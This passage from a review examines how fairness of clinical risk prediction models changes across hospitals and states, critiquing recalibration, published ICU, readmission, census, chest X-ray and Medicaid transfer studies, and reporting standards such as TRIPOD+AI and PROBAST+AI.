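Recalibrating a model takes little effort and usually improves the overall performance figures. Van Amsterdam expects diagnostic models to need it in any new population, and Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to adjust models to local data. But recalibration fits predictions to the local records on average, so it can reproduce errors in those records and leave predictions inaccurate for some groups of patients.

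Recalibrating a model on all patients together can make it less accurate for one group. Suppose two groups are the same size and the model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, but the true risk is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Because 15% of all patients have the outcome, recalibration lowers everyone's predicted risk to 15%. This corrects the average, but the model now underestimates risk in group A, where it was correct before. A clinic with a threshold of 18% would stop flagging group A's patients, even though their true risk is above it. Recalibrating each group separately would avoid this, but it makes race or ethnicity part of the prediction and requires enough outcomes in every group.

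Incomplete records can make an accurate model look wrong. If 20% of group B's patients have a disease but doctors diagnose it in only 12%, a model that predicts 20% will appear to overestimate their risk. Recalibrating the model to these records would lower its predictions for group B, directing less attention to people whose illnesses doctors were already missing.

Successful treatment can have the same effect. Suppose flagged patients have a 20% risk without treatment, and treatment halves it. The recorded outcome rate will then be 10%. If the clinic recalibrates the model to that rate and its threshold for flagging is 15%, it will stop flagging these patients, and they will lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

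Recalibration can also hide a fixable fault. If Singh and colleagues had recalibrated their readmission model immediately, its average predictions would have improved, but the records of emergency visits would still have been wrong. Correcting those records later would then have made the predictions inaccurate again.

A badly calibrated model still needs correcting, but the hospital should first compare predicted and observed risks within each group and check how outcomes and treatments enter the records. It should then test the recalibrated model on patients whose data were not used in the recalibration. If the cause is still unclear, the hospital can do as Schrouff and colleagues suggest and run the model without letting it influence care until there are enough outcomes to judge it. It can also use the model only for patients for whom the test results were convincing, though that may leave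 out the groups with the least data.

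## What tests across hospitals and states have found

Researchers have tested prediction models across American hospitals and states using intensive-care and hospital discharge records, X-rays and census surveys. Most found that fairness results differ from place to place, but some of the differences are no larger than chance would produce, and few of the tests can show what caused the rest.

### Intensive-care mortality in ten hospitals and four regions

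*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* covers 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all in one provider's telehealth program. The researchers used logistic regression to predict death in the hospital from 14 facts about a patient's first day, such as age, temperature and urine output. They did not include race as a predictor.

They first took the ten hospitals with the most stays, built a model on patients from one and tested it on patients from another, using 1,631 stays from each. They then grouped all the hospitals into the Northeast, South, Midwest and West, and repeated this between regions, using 5,000 stays from each. To measure fairness, they put Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in a minority group and everyone else in a majority group. They compared the two groups' false negative rates, here the share of deaths that the model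 failed to flag. They ran each test on 100 random subsamples. The table gives the median result, with the range of the middle half in parentheses.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the test patients | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUC after the move | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
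| Racial gap in false negative rate, ignoring direction | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |
| Racial gap in calibration slope, ignoring direction | 0.159 (0.076 to 0.293) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.167) |

The researchers concluded that pooling hospitals by region improved accuracy and calibration but did not reduce racial disparities. The figures support this contrast only weakly, because the gap in false negative rates more than halved, from 0.093 to 0.040.

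The AUC figure of −0.001 and the racial gap of 0.040 also measure different things. The AUC figure is a median change, so gains and losses can offset each other. If patients in the West were easier to rank than patients in the South, a model's AUC would rise when it was moved west and fall when it was moved south, and the median change would be close to zero. The racial gap is the absolute difference between groups in the test region, so gaps favoring different groups do not offset each other. It would be above zero even if moving the model had changed nothing.

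The hospital with the most stays had an unusually low mortality rate, and models built there lost a median of 0.087 in AUC at other hospitals. The baseline for these comparisons is imprecise, though, because the researchers measured each model's AUC at its own hospital on the 10% of patients they had held back, or about 163 stays. At the study's typical mortality rates of 3.9% to 9.3%, that means roughly 6 to 15 deaths.

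### How much of the racial gap could be chance

One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, 3.2% of its total. At typical mortality rates, three to seven of them would have died, so correctly flagging one more of these deaths would lower the group's false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this hospital's fairness results differ considerably from those of the others.

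A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain most of the gap elsewhere too. Assume that 6% of patients die, that 15% belong to the minority group, and that the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. A test on 1,631 patients then includes about 15 minority deaths, and half of such tests will show a gap of about 0.09 or more. With 5,000 patients there are about 45 minority deaths, and half of the tests will show a gap of 0.05 or more. The study's medians were 0.093 and 0.040. Real hospitals vary around these assumptions, but models with no racial gap could have produced medians like these, as could models with real gaps of several points.

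The researchers highlight two cases in which a model from one region was applied in another. In the West, a model from the Midwest missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients, by 6.36 percentage points (95% interval −7.66 to 17.42). For a model from the Northeast, the difference in the West was 8.06 points (95% interval −3.81 to 19.74). Both intervals include zero, but the researchers report that both gaps are greater than zero, citing a t-test with a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

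The t-test treats the 100 subsamples as 100 separate studies, but they all came from the same patients. Drawing 1,000 subsamples would make the p-value much smaller without adding any patients. The test shows that the average gap across subsamples of these patients is above zero, but not whether the gap would appear in other patients from the same regions.

Two design choices also make the gaps hard to interpret. The researchers set the threshold at each test hospital's own mortality rate, so it changed from one hospital to the next. They also combined three minority groups whose proportions vary around the country.

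The researchers then tried to explain the differences. A maximum mean discrepancy test found that every pair of hospitals differed significantly, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of performance. An algorithm that infers a causal graph from the data linked the hospital directly to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory results. It also linked race directly to nine predictors, four of which varied by hospital. Clinical differences between racial groups therefore seem to vary among hospitals, which could change a fairness gap, but the researchers did not estimate how much of any gap this explained.

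### Readmission in Maryland and Florida

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 10.6 million discharges from 2016 to 2019, 1.9 million in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida, so small samples are much less of a problem. Black patients accounted for 34% of discharges in Maryland and 17% in Florida. The two states also pay for care differently. Maryland's payment system covers all insurers, and Florida has not expanded Medicaid.

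The researchers applied three existing models to both states, rather than building a model in one state and testing it in the other. Two of them, LACE and HOSPITAL, are point scores that hospital staff use to identify patients at high risk of an unplanned return within 30 days. HOSPITAL normally includes two blood tests that were not in the data, so the researchers adjusted the score. The third model came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The researchers tested it with its published coefficients and again after retraining it on half of each state's eligible patients.

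The table shows the rate for Black patients minus the rate for white patients, in percentage points.

| Model | False negative rate, Maryland | False negative rate, Florida | False positive rate, Maryland | False positive rate, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | −10 | −11 | +5 | +5 |
| HOSPITAL | −7 | −12 | +2 | +2 |
| CMS, as published | −10 | −18 | +11 | +13 |
| CMS, retrained | −5 | −13 | +4 | +8 |

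In both states, every model missed a larger share of white patients' readmissions, and raised more false alarms and made more errors overall for Black patients. The models also missed more readmissions among people from higher-income ZIP codes and raised more false alarms among people from the poorest quarter. The income gap in false negative rates was similar in the two states, at 3 to 6 points in Maryland and 5 to 7 in Florida.

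The size of the racial gap and the ranking of the models were less consistent. The retrained CMS model had the smallest racial gap in false negative rates in Maryland, but LACE had the smallest in Florida.

Chance does not plausibly explain most of these differences. LACE's 10-point gap in Maryland is based on nearly 200,000 readmissions, so the study's p-value of 0.41 for that gap is almost certainly a mistake.

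The models had higher false negative rates for white patients, so white patients who went on to return to the hospital would more often have missed out on extra help after leaving. This gap may partly reflect a difference in risk, because Black patients returned more often, at 12.8% against 11.1% in Maryland and 17.1% against 13.9% in Florida. When one group has higher risks, a single threshold tends to give it fewer false negatives and more false positives, as in the Broward County example.

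The published rates also imply that, among patients whom LACE flagged in Maryland, about 25% of Black patients and 24% of white patients returned. In Florida, the figures were about 32% and 27%. Flagged Black patients in Florida were therefore at higher risk than flagged white patients, which does not support offering them less help.

Wang and colleagues suggest that white patients may use hospitals more readily when their risk is low, while Black patients may put off care they need. Some apparent false alarms would then be patients who should have returned to the hospital but did not. The data also leave out readmissions to hospitals in other states. These explanations are reasonable, but discharge records can't confirm them.

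Results also varied among hospitals, more widely in Florida than in Maryland. In both states, the racial gaps were closer to zero in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients. For LACE and HOSPITAL, which have fixed thresholds, a change in group shares alone can't change the expected gap, so these hospitals must differ in some other way. In Maryland, the hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black were in poor neighborhoods, and both their Black and white patients had above-average readmission rates. The gap may have been small there because the two groups had more similar risks.

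Retraining the CMS model cut its racial gap in false negative rates by 5 points in each state. It's not clear how much of this came from the new coefficients, because the researchers also chose a new threshold for each version of the model.

### Fairness corrections in census data

A developer can also change a model to reduce a fairness gap. The best evidence on whether such a correction still works in another state comes from census data and concerns social rather than clinical outcomes. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) created five prediction tasks from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, including whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job or has public health insurance.

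In one study's main test, researchers trained an income model on data from one state and applied it to the other 49. They measured demographic parity, which requires a model to give a positive prediction to the same share of people in each racial group. They then corrected the model by setting a separate threshold for each group so that it achieved parity in the state it was trained on.

Both accuracy and parity varied substantially among the test states, with or without the correction, and could improve or worsen. A model that achieved parity in its training state could fail to do so in another. The theory predicts this, because incomes, education and occupations within each group differ from state to state. The result does not show that a correction to error rates would fail for the same reason, though Ding and colleagues report similar results for other fairness measures.

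Models transferred better across years than across states. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap stayed almost constant, and a correction made in 2014 still worked in 2018. Stable results over several years therefore don't show that a model will be equally fair in another state.

Correcting a model to achieve parity lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by close to 5 in others. Training and correcting a separate model for each state gave an overall accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for one corrected national model. Both approaches left a racial gap of under 1 point.

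Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used the same income task but compared error rates. They trained a separate model for each state and Puerto Rico, tested it on all the others, and compared the results with those of a national model trained without data from the test state. The national model usually had smaller gaps in error rates between groups, and its gaps varied less. Fairness corrections reduced the gaps for both kinds of model, but the state models still did worse, and the corrections made them treat the two minority groups, "Black" and "Other", more unequally.

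The national model's advantage may come from the size of its dataset as much as from the diversity of the people in it. The national data included almost 1.7 million people, while Wyoming's included 3,154. Some of the extreme results are also likely due to chance, since the Montana data included only 20 Black people. Inaccurate models can also have small gaps between groups. In Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people earned more than $50,000, the gap in false negative rates was small because the model misclassified almost every high earner in every group.

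### A 2026 test from California to seven other states

Demographic parity is a poor fit for most clinical models because groups often have different rates of disease. In a newer study, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) tested a correction that aims for equal sensitivity. They trained models on 20,000 Californians to predict public insurance coverage, then tested each model on 5,000 other Californians and 5,000 people from each of seven other states. They repeated this 100 times.

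They compared five racial and ethnic groups by dividing the lowest group's sensitivity by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity. They also counted how many of the 100 runs showed a statistically significant difference among the groups. The table compares a plain model with one trained under a standard constraint to equalize sensitivity in California.

| Test state | Ratio, plain | Ratio, constrained | Significant runs, plain | Significant runs, constrained |
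|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.74 | 0.78 | 21 | 6 |
| Arizona | 0.73 | 0.75 | 14 | 10 |
| Florida | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10 | 12 |
| Illinois | 0.75 | 0.75 | 22 | 10 |
| Georgia | 0.77 | 0.75 | 7 | 22 |
| New York | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3 | 13 |
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.72 | 5 | 13 |
| Massachusetts | 0.76 | 0.69 | 6 | 35 |

The constraint helped in California and Arizona. It lowered the ratio in the other six states, although by less than 0.01 in Florida and Illinois, and Illinois had fewer significant differences with the constraint. In Massachusetts, it raised the number of runs with a significant difference from 6 to 35. Dentcheva and Tian attribute this to overfitting to the California data. When they divided people into ten groups by both sex and race, the constraint lowered the ratio in all eight states, though only slightly in California.

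The ratios make the models look less fair than they probably are. In Texas, the plain model's ratio averaged 0.75, yet only 5 runs in 100 showed a significant difference, which is what chance alone would produce. Some groups were small, which exaggerates the difference between the lowest and highest results. This affects both models, so comparing them is still useful.

The researchers ran the study mainly to promote their own training method, which had the highest ratio in every state, from 0.79 to 0.84. But in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where public coverage is much less common, it had the lowest F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who had the outcome. In these tests, no independent group compared the methods on clinical data, so it's too early to recommend the researchers' method for hospitals.

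### Chest X-rays

Clinical evidence also indicates that corrections may not work in a new place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from five other collections in the United States and abroad. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. The researchers compared how often the models missed illness in groups defined by age, race, sex, and sex and race together.

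On the Boston images, ordinary models had gaps in error rates of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Two kinds of correction greatly reduced these gaps with little loss of AUC. One gave more weight to groups on which the model did badly, and the other trained the model to discard information that revealed a patient's demographic group. Even in Boston, though, models for "no finding" with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

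The researchers then checked whether the models that did best in Boston also did best elsewhere. They did on overall AUC, but the fairness results depended on the task and the groups. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups. It was −0.50 for a collapsed lung across groups defined by sex and race, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and group, 5 had a negative correlation and another 3 had a positive one below 0.5.

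In the other eight combinations, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere at least moderately well, but a developer could not have known in advance which combinations those would be.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the Boston data. On average, the models whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps elsewhere than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, is not credible, because no rank test on the 42 combinations of dataset, task and group compared could give a value that small. The researchers apparently counted resamples of the same results as independent evidence, much as the intensive-care study did. The finding is promising but needs to be tested at new hospitals.

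Race is the least tested attribute in the study. Only the Boston collection and one from Stanford record it, so the results for race outside Boston come from a single place in California. The researchers also chose thresholds separately for each dataset, which could change a gap.

To see which group a move had affected, Yang and colleagues split the gap in the new place into three parts:

gap in new place = gap at home + change in error rate for group 1 − change in error rate for group 2

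In one example, a model for "no finding" called more sick patients healthy after it was moved from Stanford to Boston. The share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap between them from almost zero to 3.2 points. Splitting the change by sex can't show whether the women in Boston had different illnesses, or whether the images or labels differed.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

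People often suggest training an unfair model on more data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with 12 large hospitals from the same intensive-care database as the mortality study. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from one of the 12 hospitals to the training data and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

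The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choices of added data. The last three columns show the results when the researchers also recalibrated the model.

| | Best | Median | Worst | Best, recalibrated | Median, recalibrated | Worst, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
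| White patients | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other patients | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

Adding data could help or hurt, and the effect often differed by group. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. Even adding more patients from the same hospital did not help every group.

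Tan and colleagues then tried to predict which data would improve accuracy for a target group. Choosing a source with a larger share or number of patients from that group did not reliably help, and neither did choosing one where patients in the group were most like those at the test hospital. Adding Black patients from other states may therefore not be enough to make a model fair in Mississippi.

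The only measure that tracked the results was the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. Accuracy rose as that difference shrank. But the two are related by definition, because a model that flags far too many or too few patients must make errors. Calculating the difference also requires outcomes from the test hospital, so the measure isn't much help to a hospital that doesn't have them yet.

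Chance also limits this study. Two of the hospitals each had just over 40 Black patients among more than 2,500, so a random test sample of 400 would include about six or seven Black patients. One more correct prediction would raise accuracy for that group by about 15 percentage points. Picking the best and worst of 12 sources exaggerates the range further.

The researchers conclude that choosing data carefully matters more than recalibration, but they compare the best data without recalibration to the worst data with it, which favors data choice. They also write that combining the two gives better worst-case results, but in their table this is true only for white patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst case worse, especially for patients in the "Other" category.

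### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly that a fairness correction fitted in one place may fail in another. The census tests and the X-ray study both found this, using unrelated data and different kinds of model. The studies also suggest that overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness in a new place. In the X-ray study, AUC carried over even when fairness did not. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* found that hospitals where a model had a good AUC did not consistently have small racial gaps, although much of the variation in those gaps may be noise.

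Tests have produced conflicting results on whether broader training data help. The national income model did better than the state models, but adding data from other hospitals had mixed effects in intensive care. These results may be compatible, because a national dataset includes people from places much like the test state, whereas a single extra hospital may resemble the test hospital in some ways and differ in others.

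Studies also disagree about whether the similarity of two populations predicts how well a model will transfer. Both intensive-care studies found little or no relationship. Ghodsi and colleagues argue that their measure of similarity, again the maximum mean discrepancy, explains their results well, but the three states they single out do not fit this explanation. North Carolina was the most similar to other states and had a combined gap in error rates of 0.35. Massachusetts was the least similar and had a gap of 0.30, while Idaho was in the middle and had a gap of 0.17.

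The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. All three census studies and the WhyShift results in the previous section use the same survey, and both intensive-care studies use the same hospitals. The two studies from 2026 usefully extend the earlier work. One shows that a correction for equal sensitivity can fail in a new state, as a correction for demographic parity did earlier. The other shows that adding data does not reliably help. But neither provides new clinical evidence about states, because the first predicts insurance coverage and the second reuses patient data from 2014 and 2015.

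### Separating population mix from other differences

None of these studies measures how much of a change in a fairness gap is due to different patients and how much is due to a different relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes. Methods for doing this exist, but researchers have applied them to the census data mostly to explain losses of accuracy. Where the model and threshold stayed the same, researchers can still rule out a difference in each group's share of the patients as the explanation.

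| Study | What differed between tests | What it can show about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* | Model, patients and threshold | Which variables differ between hospitals, but not how much of a gap they explain |
| Wang and colleagues, LACE and HOSPITAL | Patients only | Group shares do not explain the difference between states |
| Wang and colleagues, CMS models | Patients and threshold, and the coefficients when retrained | Little |
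| Ding and colleagues | Patients only, for each trained model | Group shares do not explain the changes |
| Dentcheva and Tian | Patients only, for each trained model | Group shares do not explain the changes, apart from their effect on sampling error |
| Ghodsi and colleagues | Patients, and the model when comparing training states | Little about why one state's model is fairer than another's |
| Yang and colleagues | Patients, images and threshold | Which group's error rate changed, but not why |
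| Tan and colleagues | Training data | Larger group shares in training do not reliably help |

The clearest clinical evidence therefore comes from the two point-based scores in the readmission study. Black patients' share of discharges was twice as high in Maryland as in Florida, but LACE's racial gap in false negative rates was almost the same in both states, at 10 and 11 percentage points. The gap should stay the same if the states differ only in their racial mix, though other differences between them could also have canceled out.

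HOSPITAL's gap, by contrast, grew from 7 points in Maryland to 12 in Florida. Its false negative rate was 4 points lower in Florida for white patients and 10 points lower for Black patients. The difference in group shares can't account for these changes. Black patients in Florida may have been sicker relative to white patients than they were in Maryland, hospitals may have recorded their illnesses differently, or the same score may have corresponded to a different risk. To find out, researchers would have to standardize the two states' patients on age, illness and insurance within each racial group and compare the gaps again.

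## Judging a published study: a Washington model tested in Virginia

Readers can often check a study's conclusions against its own tables. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* is good practice for this because, unlike the opioid and readmission studies, it built a model in one state, tested it in another and reported a racial fairness gap. It found that a simple Washington model ranked Virginia's Medicaid members about as well as the most elaborate alternative but had a very large racial gap, while some models adapted to Virginia had much smaller gaps. But several of the published figures contradict one another, including those behind the fairness result.

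### What such a study should report

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that authors should report about any clinical prediction model. The list replaces the original TRIPOD checklist of 2015. For a test in another state, the most important items are:

- where the patients came from and how well they represent the intended population
- how the development and test data differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome, with a side-by-side comparison
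- the number of outcomes and the amount of missing data in each source
- whether researchers prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for every demographic group
- performance with confidence intervals, including for key demographic groups

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a study reports these items. A study with a high score can still be unsound, because the checklist covers only what authors disclose.

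A companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, applies to data from several hospitals, regions or studies. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* lists the items to report, including the model's performance in each place, with a measure of uncertainty, and how much performance varies among places. For a two-state study, this means reporting results for both states.

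Readers can judge whether the results are trustworthy using the tool in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 18 questions about how researchers tested a model, covering four domains: patients and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For example, readers check whether researchers measured the predictors in a similar way for everyone, whether the sample was large enough, and whether information leaked from the test data. They then rate each domain's risk of bias, meaning the risk of a systematic error in the measured performance. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, one high-risk domain makes the whole test high-risk. Readers rate applicability separately, since a well-run test may still involve the wrong patients for their purpose.

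The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the geographic setting as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 10 sets no maximum fairness gap or minimum number of patients per group.

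These requirements are law but do not apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need such data because they cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

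### The design and main results

Staff of Waymark, which runs the care programs in both states, helped write the study. The paper states that the results may not apply to other states. The models predict whether a member of a program for high-risk patients will visit an emergency department or stay in a hospital in the next 12 months.

| | Washington | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20,744 | 28,901 |
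| Black members | 12.4% | 43.9% |
| Members with the outcome | 9.4% | 25.6% |
| Members used for training | 14,520 | Up to 20,231 |
| Members held out for testing | 3,112 | 5,781 |

Basu and colleagues compared nine models on the Virginia test set. The table covers the eight for which they reported fairness results. The ninth, a simple average of the others' predictions, had an AUC of 0.718.

| Model | Description | AUC | Equalized odds difference by race |
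|---|---|---|---|
| Washington model | Logistic regression trained only in Washington | 0.725 | 0.897 |
| Virginia model | Logistic regression trained on 2,023 Virginians | 0.628 | 0.529 |
| Causal transfer | Logistic regression weighted for differences in patients | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Meta-ensemble | Combines the other seven, using 18,208 Virginians | 0.728 | 0.541 |
| Enhanced MAML | Neural network designed to adapt from few examples | 0.677 | 0.157 |
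| Domain-adversarial network | Neural network trained to ignore differences between states | 0.651 | 0.155 |
| Prototypical network | Compares each member with typical members who did and did not have the outcome | 0.550 | 0.137 |
| TabTransformer | Neural network for tabular data | 0.688 | 0.132 |

The Washington model and the meta-ensemble did not differ significantly in AUC (p = 0.454). Basu and colleagues conclude that a simple imported model plus recalibration can match complex methods. They also conclude that adapting a model to Virginia data makes it fairer, citing the last four rows. They treat an equalized odds difference of 0.10 as acceptable, and no model achieved that.

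The discrepancies described below come from recalculating the published figures and are not findings of the paper.

### Predictors that are zero for everyone

The paper's table of patient characteristics includes these rows:

| Year before prediction | Washington | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Average emergency department visits | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Average hospital stays | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Average number of medications | 6.9 | 0.0 |
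| Enrolled in managed care | 100% | 0% |

Wherever the average is zero, the standard deviation is also zero, so essentially every member had a value of zero. It is hard to believe that 20,744 people in a program for high-risk patients went a full year without an emergency visit or hospital stay, when 9.4% of them had one the following year. It is also hard to believe that 28,901 high-risk Virginians, 11.4% of whom had high blood pressure, took no medications. Most likely, these fields were empty and the software filled in zeros.

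Other entries look wrong too. The paper describes Virginia's program as mostly managed care, with data supplied by managed care organizations, yet it lists no Virginia members as enrolled in managed care. Virginia's average of 3.72 hospital stays is six times its average number of emergency visits. In a separate analysis, only 6.5% of Virginia members had a hospital stay in a year, so the 3.72 may count days or billing records instead of stays.

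Basu and colleagues report no systematic differences between the states in missing data or completeness of coding. But a check for missing values would not detect a column of zeros. They started with 127 possible predictors and removed those with almost no variation "across both states", leaving 27. That rule could easily keep a predictor that was constant in one state but varied in the other.

Past hospital use is usually one of the best guides to future use, but the Washington model could not learn its effect because it did not vary in the training data. The model could learn from the number of medications, but that number was the same for everyone in Virginia. The study therefore tested how well the model could distinguish between Virginians using only the remaining predictors, such as age, sex, race, recorded illnesses and location.

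The empty fields also cast doubt on the comparison between the states. If the Washington files lacked hospital visits in the first year, they may have lacked some in the second, and the true outcome rate may have been higher than 9.4%. Illnesses recorded during those visits would also be missing, which could help explain why only 1.5% of the Washington members had diabetes, compared with 6.8% in Virginia. Differences in the records may therefore account for some of the 16-point difference in outcome rates, which Basu and colleagues treat as the main challenge in moving the model.

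A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would answer no when asked whether the predictors were measured in a similar way for everyone. That is a strong reason to rate the predictor domain, and therefore the whole test, at high risk of bias.

### No White members

The study sorts members into six racial and ethnic groups, none of which is White. The six groups add up to 100% of members in both states, although about 70% of each state's residents are White.

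| Share of members | Washington | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 59.7% | 45.1% |
| Black | 12.4% | 43.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.6% | 0.1% |
| Pacific Islander | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Native American | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Other or unknown | 8.5% | 9.9% |

If all the White members were in the "Other or unknown" group, they would make up at most a tenth of each program. The paper attributes the mix to the areas that the insurers serve. That could explain a large Asian share in one state, but it is unlikely to explain why neither state has a White category. A coding error is more likely. The "Asian" label may mostly cover White members, since 45% White and 44% Black would be a far less surprising mix for a Virginia Medicaid program than 45% Asian. The paper's published figures can't confirm this. If so, the study compared Black members with White members who were mislabeled as Asian.

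The Hispanic figures are also odd. Only 34 of the 28,901 Virginia members are listed as Hispanic, although 11.6% of the state's residents are. Five of the 34 were in the test set. Basu and colleagues left groups with fewer than 30 people out of the fairness results, which therefore exclude Hispanic members, the second-largest group in the development data. The study provides no evidence about how well the model works for Hispanic members in Virginia.

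### A predicted risk of 100% for nearly everyone

The paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.744 for the Washington model. To calculate this, an analyst sorts patients into ten bins by predicted risk, finds the difference between the average prediction and the actual outcome rate in each bin, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight.

The error is too large to come from underestimation, although Basu and colleagues explain it that way because the model came from a state where the outcome was less common. A model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an error of only 0.256, the Virginia outcome rate. The reported error equals 1 − 0.256, which is the error of a model that predicts a risk of 100% for everyone.

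The paper also lists the Washington model's threshold as 1.000, which supports this reading because it means everyone the model flagged had a predicted risk of essentially 100%. A variable recorded differently in Virginia could cause this by adding the same large amount to everyone's log-odds. That would barely change the ranking, so the AUC could still be reasonable. But the model would flag some people and not others based on differences in predicted risk too small to appear in three decimal places.

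The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, is also inconsistent with its calibration error. Predictions with a calibration error of 0.744 must have a Brier score of at least 0.744², or 0.55, but the paper reports 0.204. The two figures must come from different predictions, perhaps before and after recalibration, although according to a note under the table, both came from before recalibration.

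### An outcome rate of 25.6% or 66%

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It depends on the sensitivity, the false positive rate and how common the outcome is, so anyone who knows the first three can work out the fourth:

odds of the outcome = precision / (1 − precision) × false positive rate / sensitivity

The Washington model's reported precision is 0.826, its sensitivity is 0.565 and its specificity is 0.767 (a false positive rate of 0.233). Multiplying the precision odds, 4.75, by the ratio of the false positive rate to the sensitivity, 0.41, gives outcome odds of about 1.96, so 66% of the people in the test had the outcome. The same calculation gives 66% for each of the other eight models, which rules out a typing error in one row. If the rate had been 25.6%, the Washington model's precision would have been about 45%.

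The confidence intervals suggest the same thing. The interval for the Washington model's specificity runs from 71.3% to 81.5%. If the test had included 5,781 people, about 4,300 of them without the outcome, the interval would be about a quarter as wide. Across the nine models, the intervals for sensitivity and specificity are consistent with a test set of about 700 to 900 people, roughly two-thirds of whom had the outcome.

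So do the Brier scores. Assigning every Virginian the average risk of 25.6% would give a Brier score of 0.190, slightly better than the best model's 0.193. If the outcome rate were 66%, assigning everyone that average would give 0.224, worse than the best model.

The accuracy table therefore seems to describe a smaller group with a much higher outcome rate, though its heading refers to all 5,781 people. A difference in outcome rate alone would not change the AUC. But if this group was selected in a way related to risk, the AUC of 0.725 might not apply to Virginia's members as a whole.

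The separate analyses of emergency visits and hospital stays are also hard to reconcile with the main results. In the emergency visit analysis, 31.9% of the Virginia test set had a visit. The main outcome counts anyone with an emergency visit or a hospital stay, so it should be at least that common, yet its rate is 25.6%. The paper describes the cohorts as the same, but this test set has 10,223 people and covers June 2024 to May 2025, while the main Virginia data cover 2020 to 2022.

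### Fairness gaps that cannot be right

The domain-adversarial network has an equalized odds difference of 0.155, so its sensitivity can't differ by more than 15.5 percentage points between any two racial groups. Its lowest sensitivity in any group is zero, so its sensitivity is at most 15.5% in every group. But the paper reports an overall sensitivity of 59.8%, and overall sensitivity can't be higher than the highest group's. The groups left out of the fairness analysis had only seven people in the test set, far too few to account for the difference.

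The other three models with small gaps have the same problem:

| Model | Lowest group sensitivity | Highest possible group sensitivity | Reported overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 29.8% | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| Prototypical network | 59.6% | 73.3% | 46.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 0% | 15.5% | 59.8% |
| Enhanced MAML | 80.0% | 95.7% | 59.5% |

The four models with large gaps pass this check, so the contradictions affect exactly the results that Basu and colleagues cite as evidence that adaptation makes models fairer.

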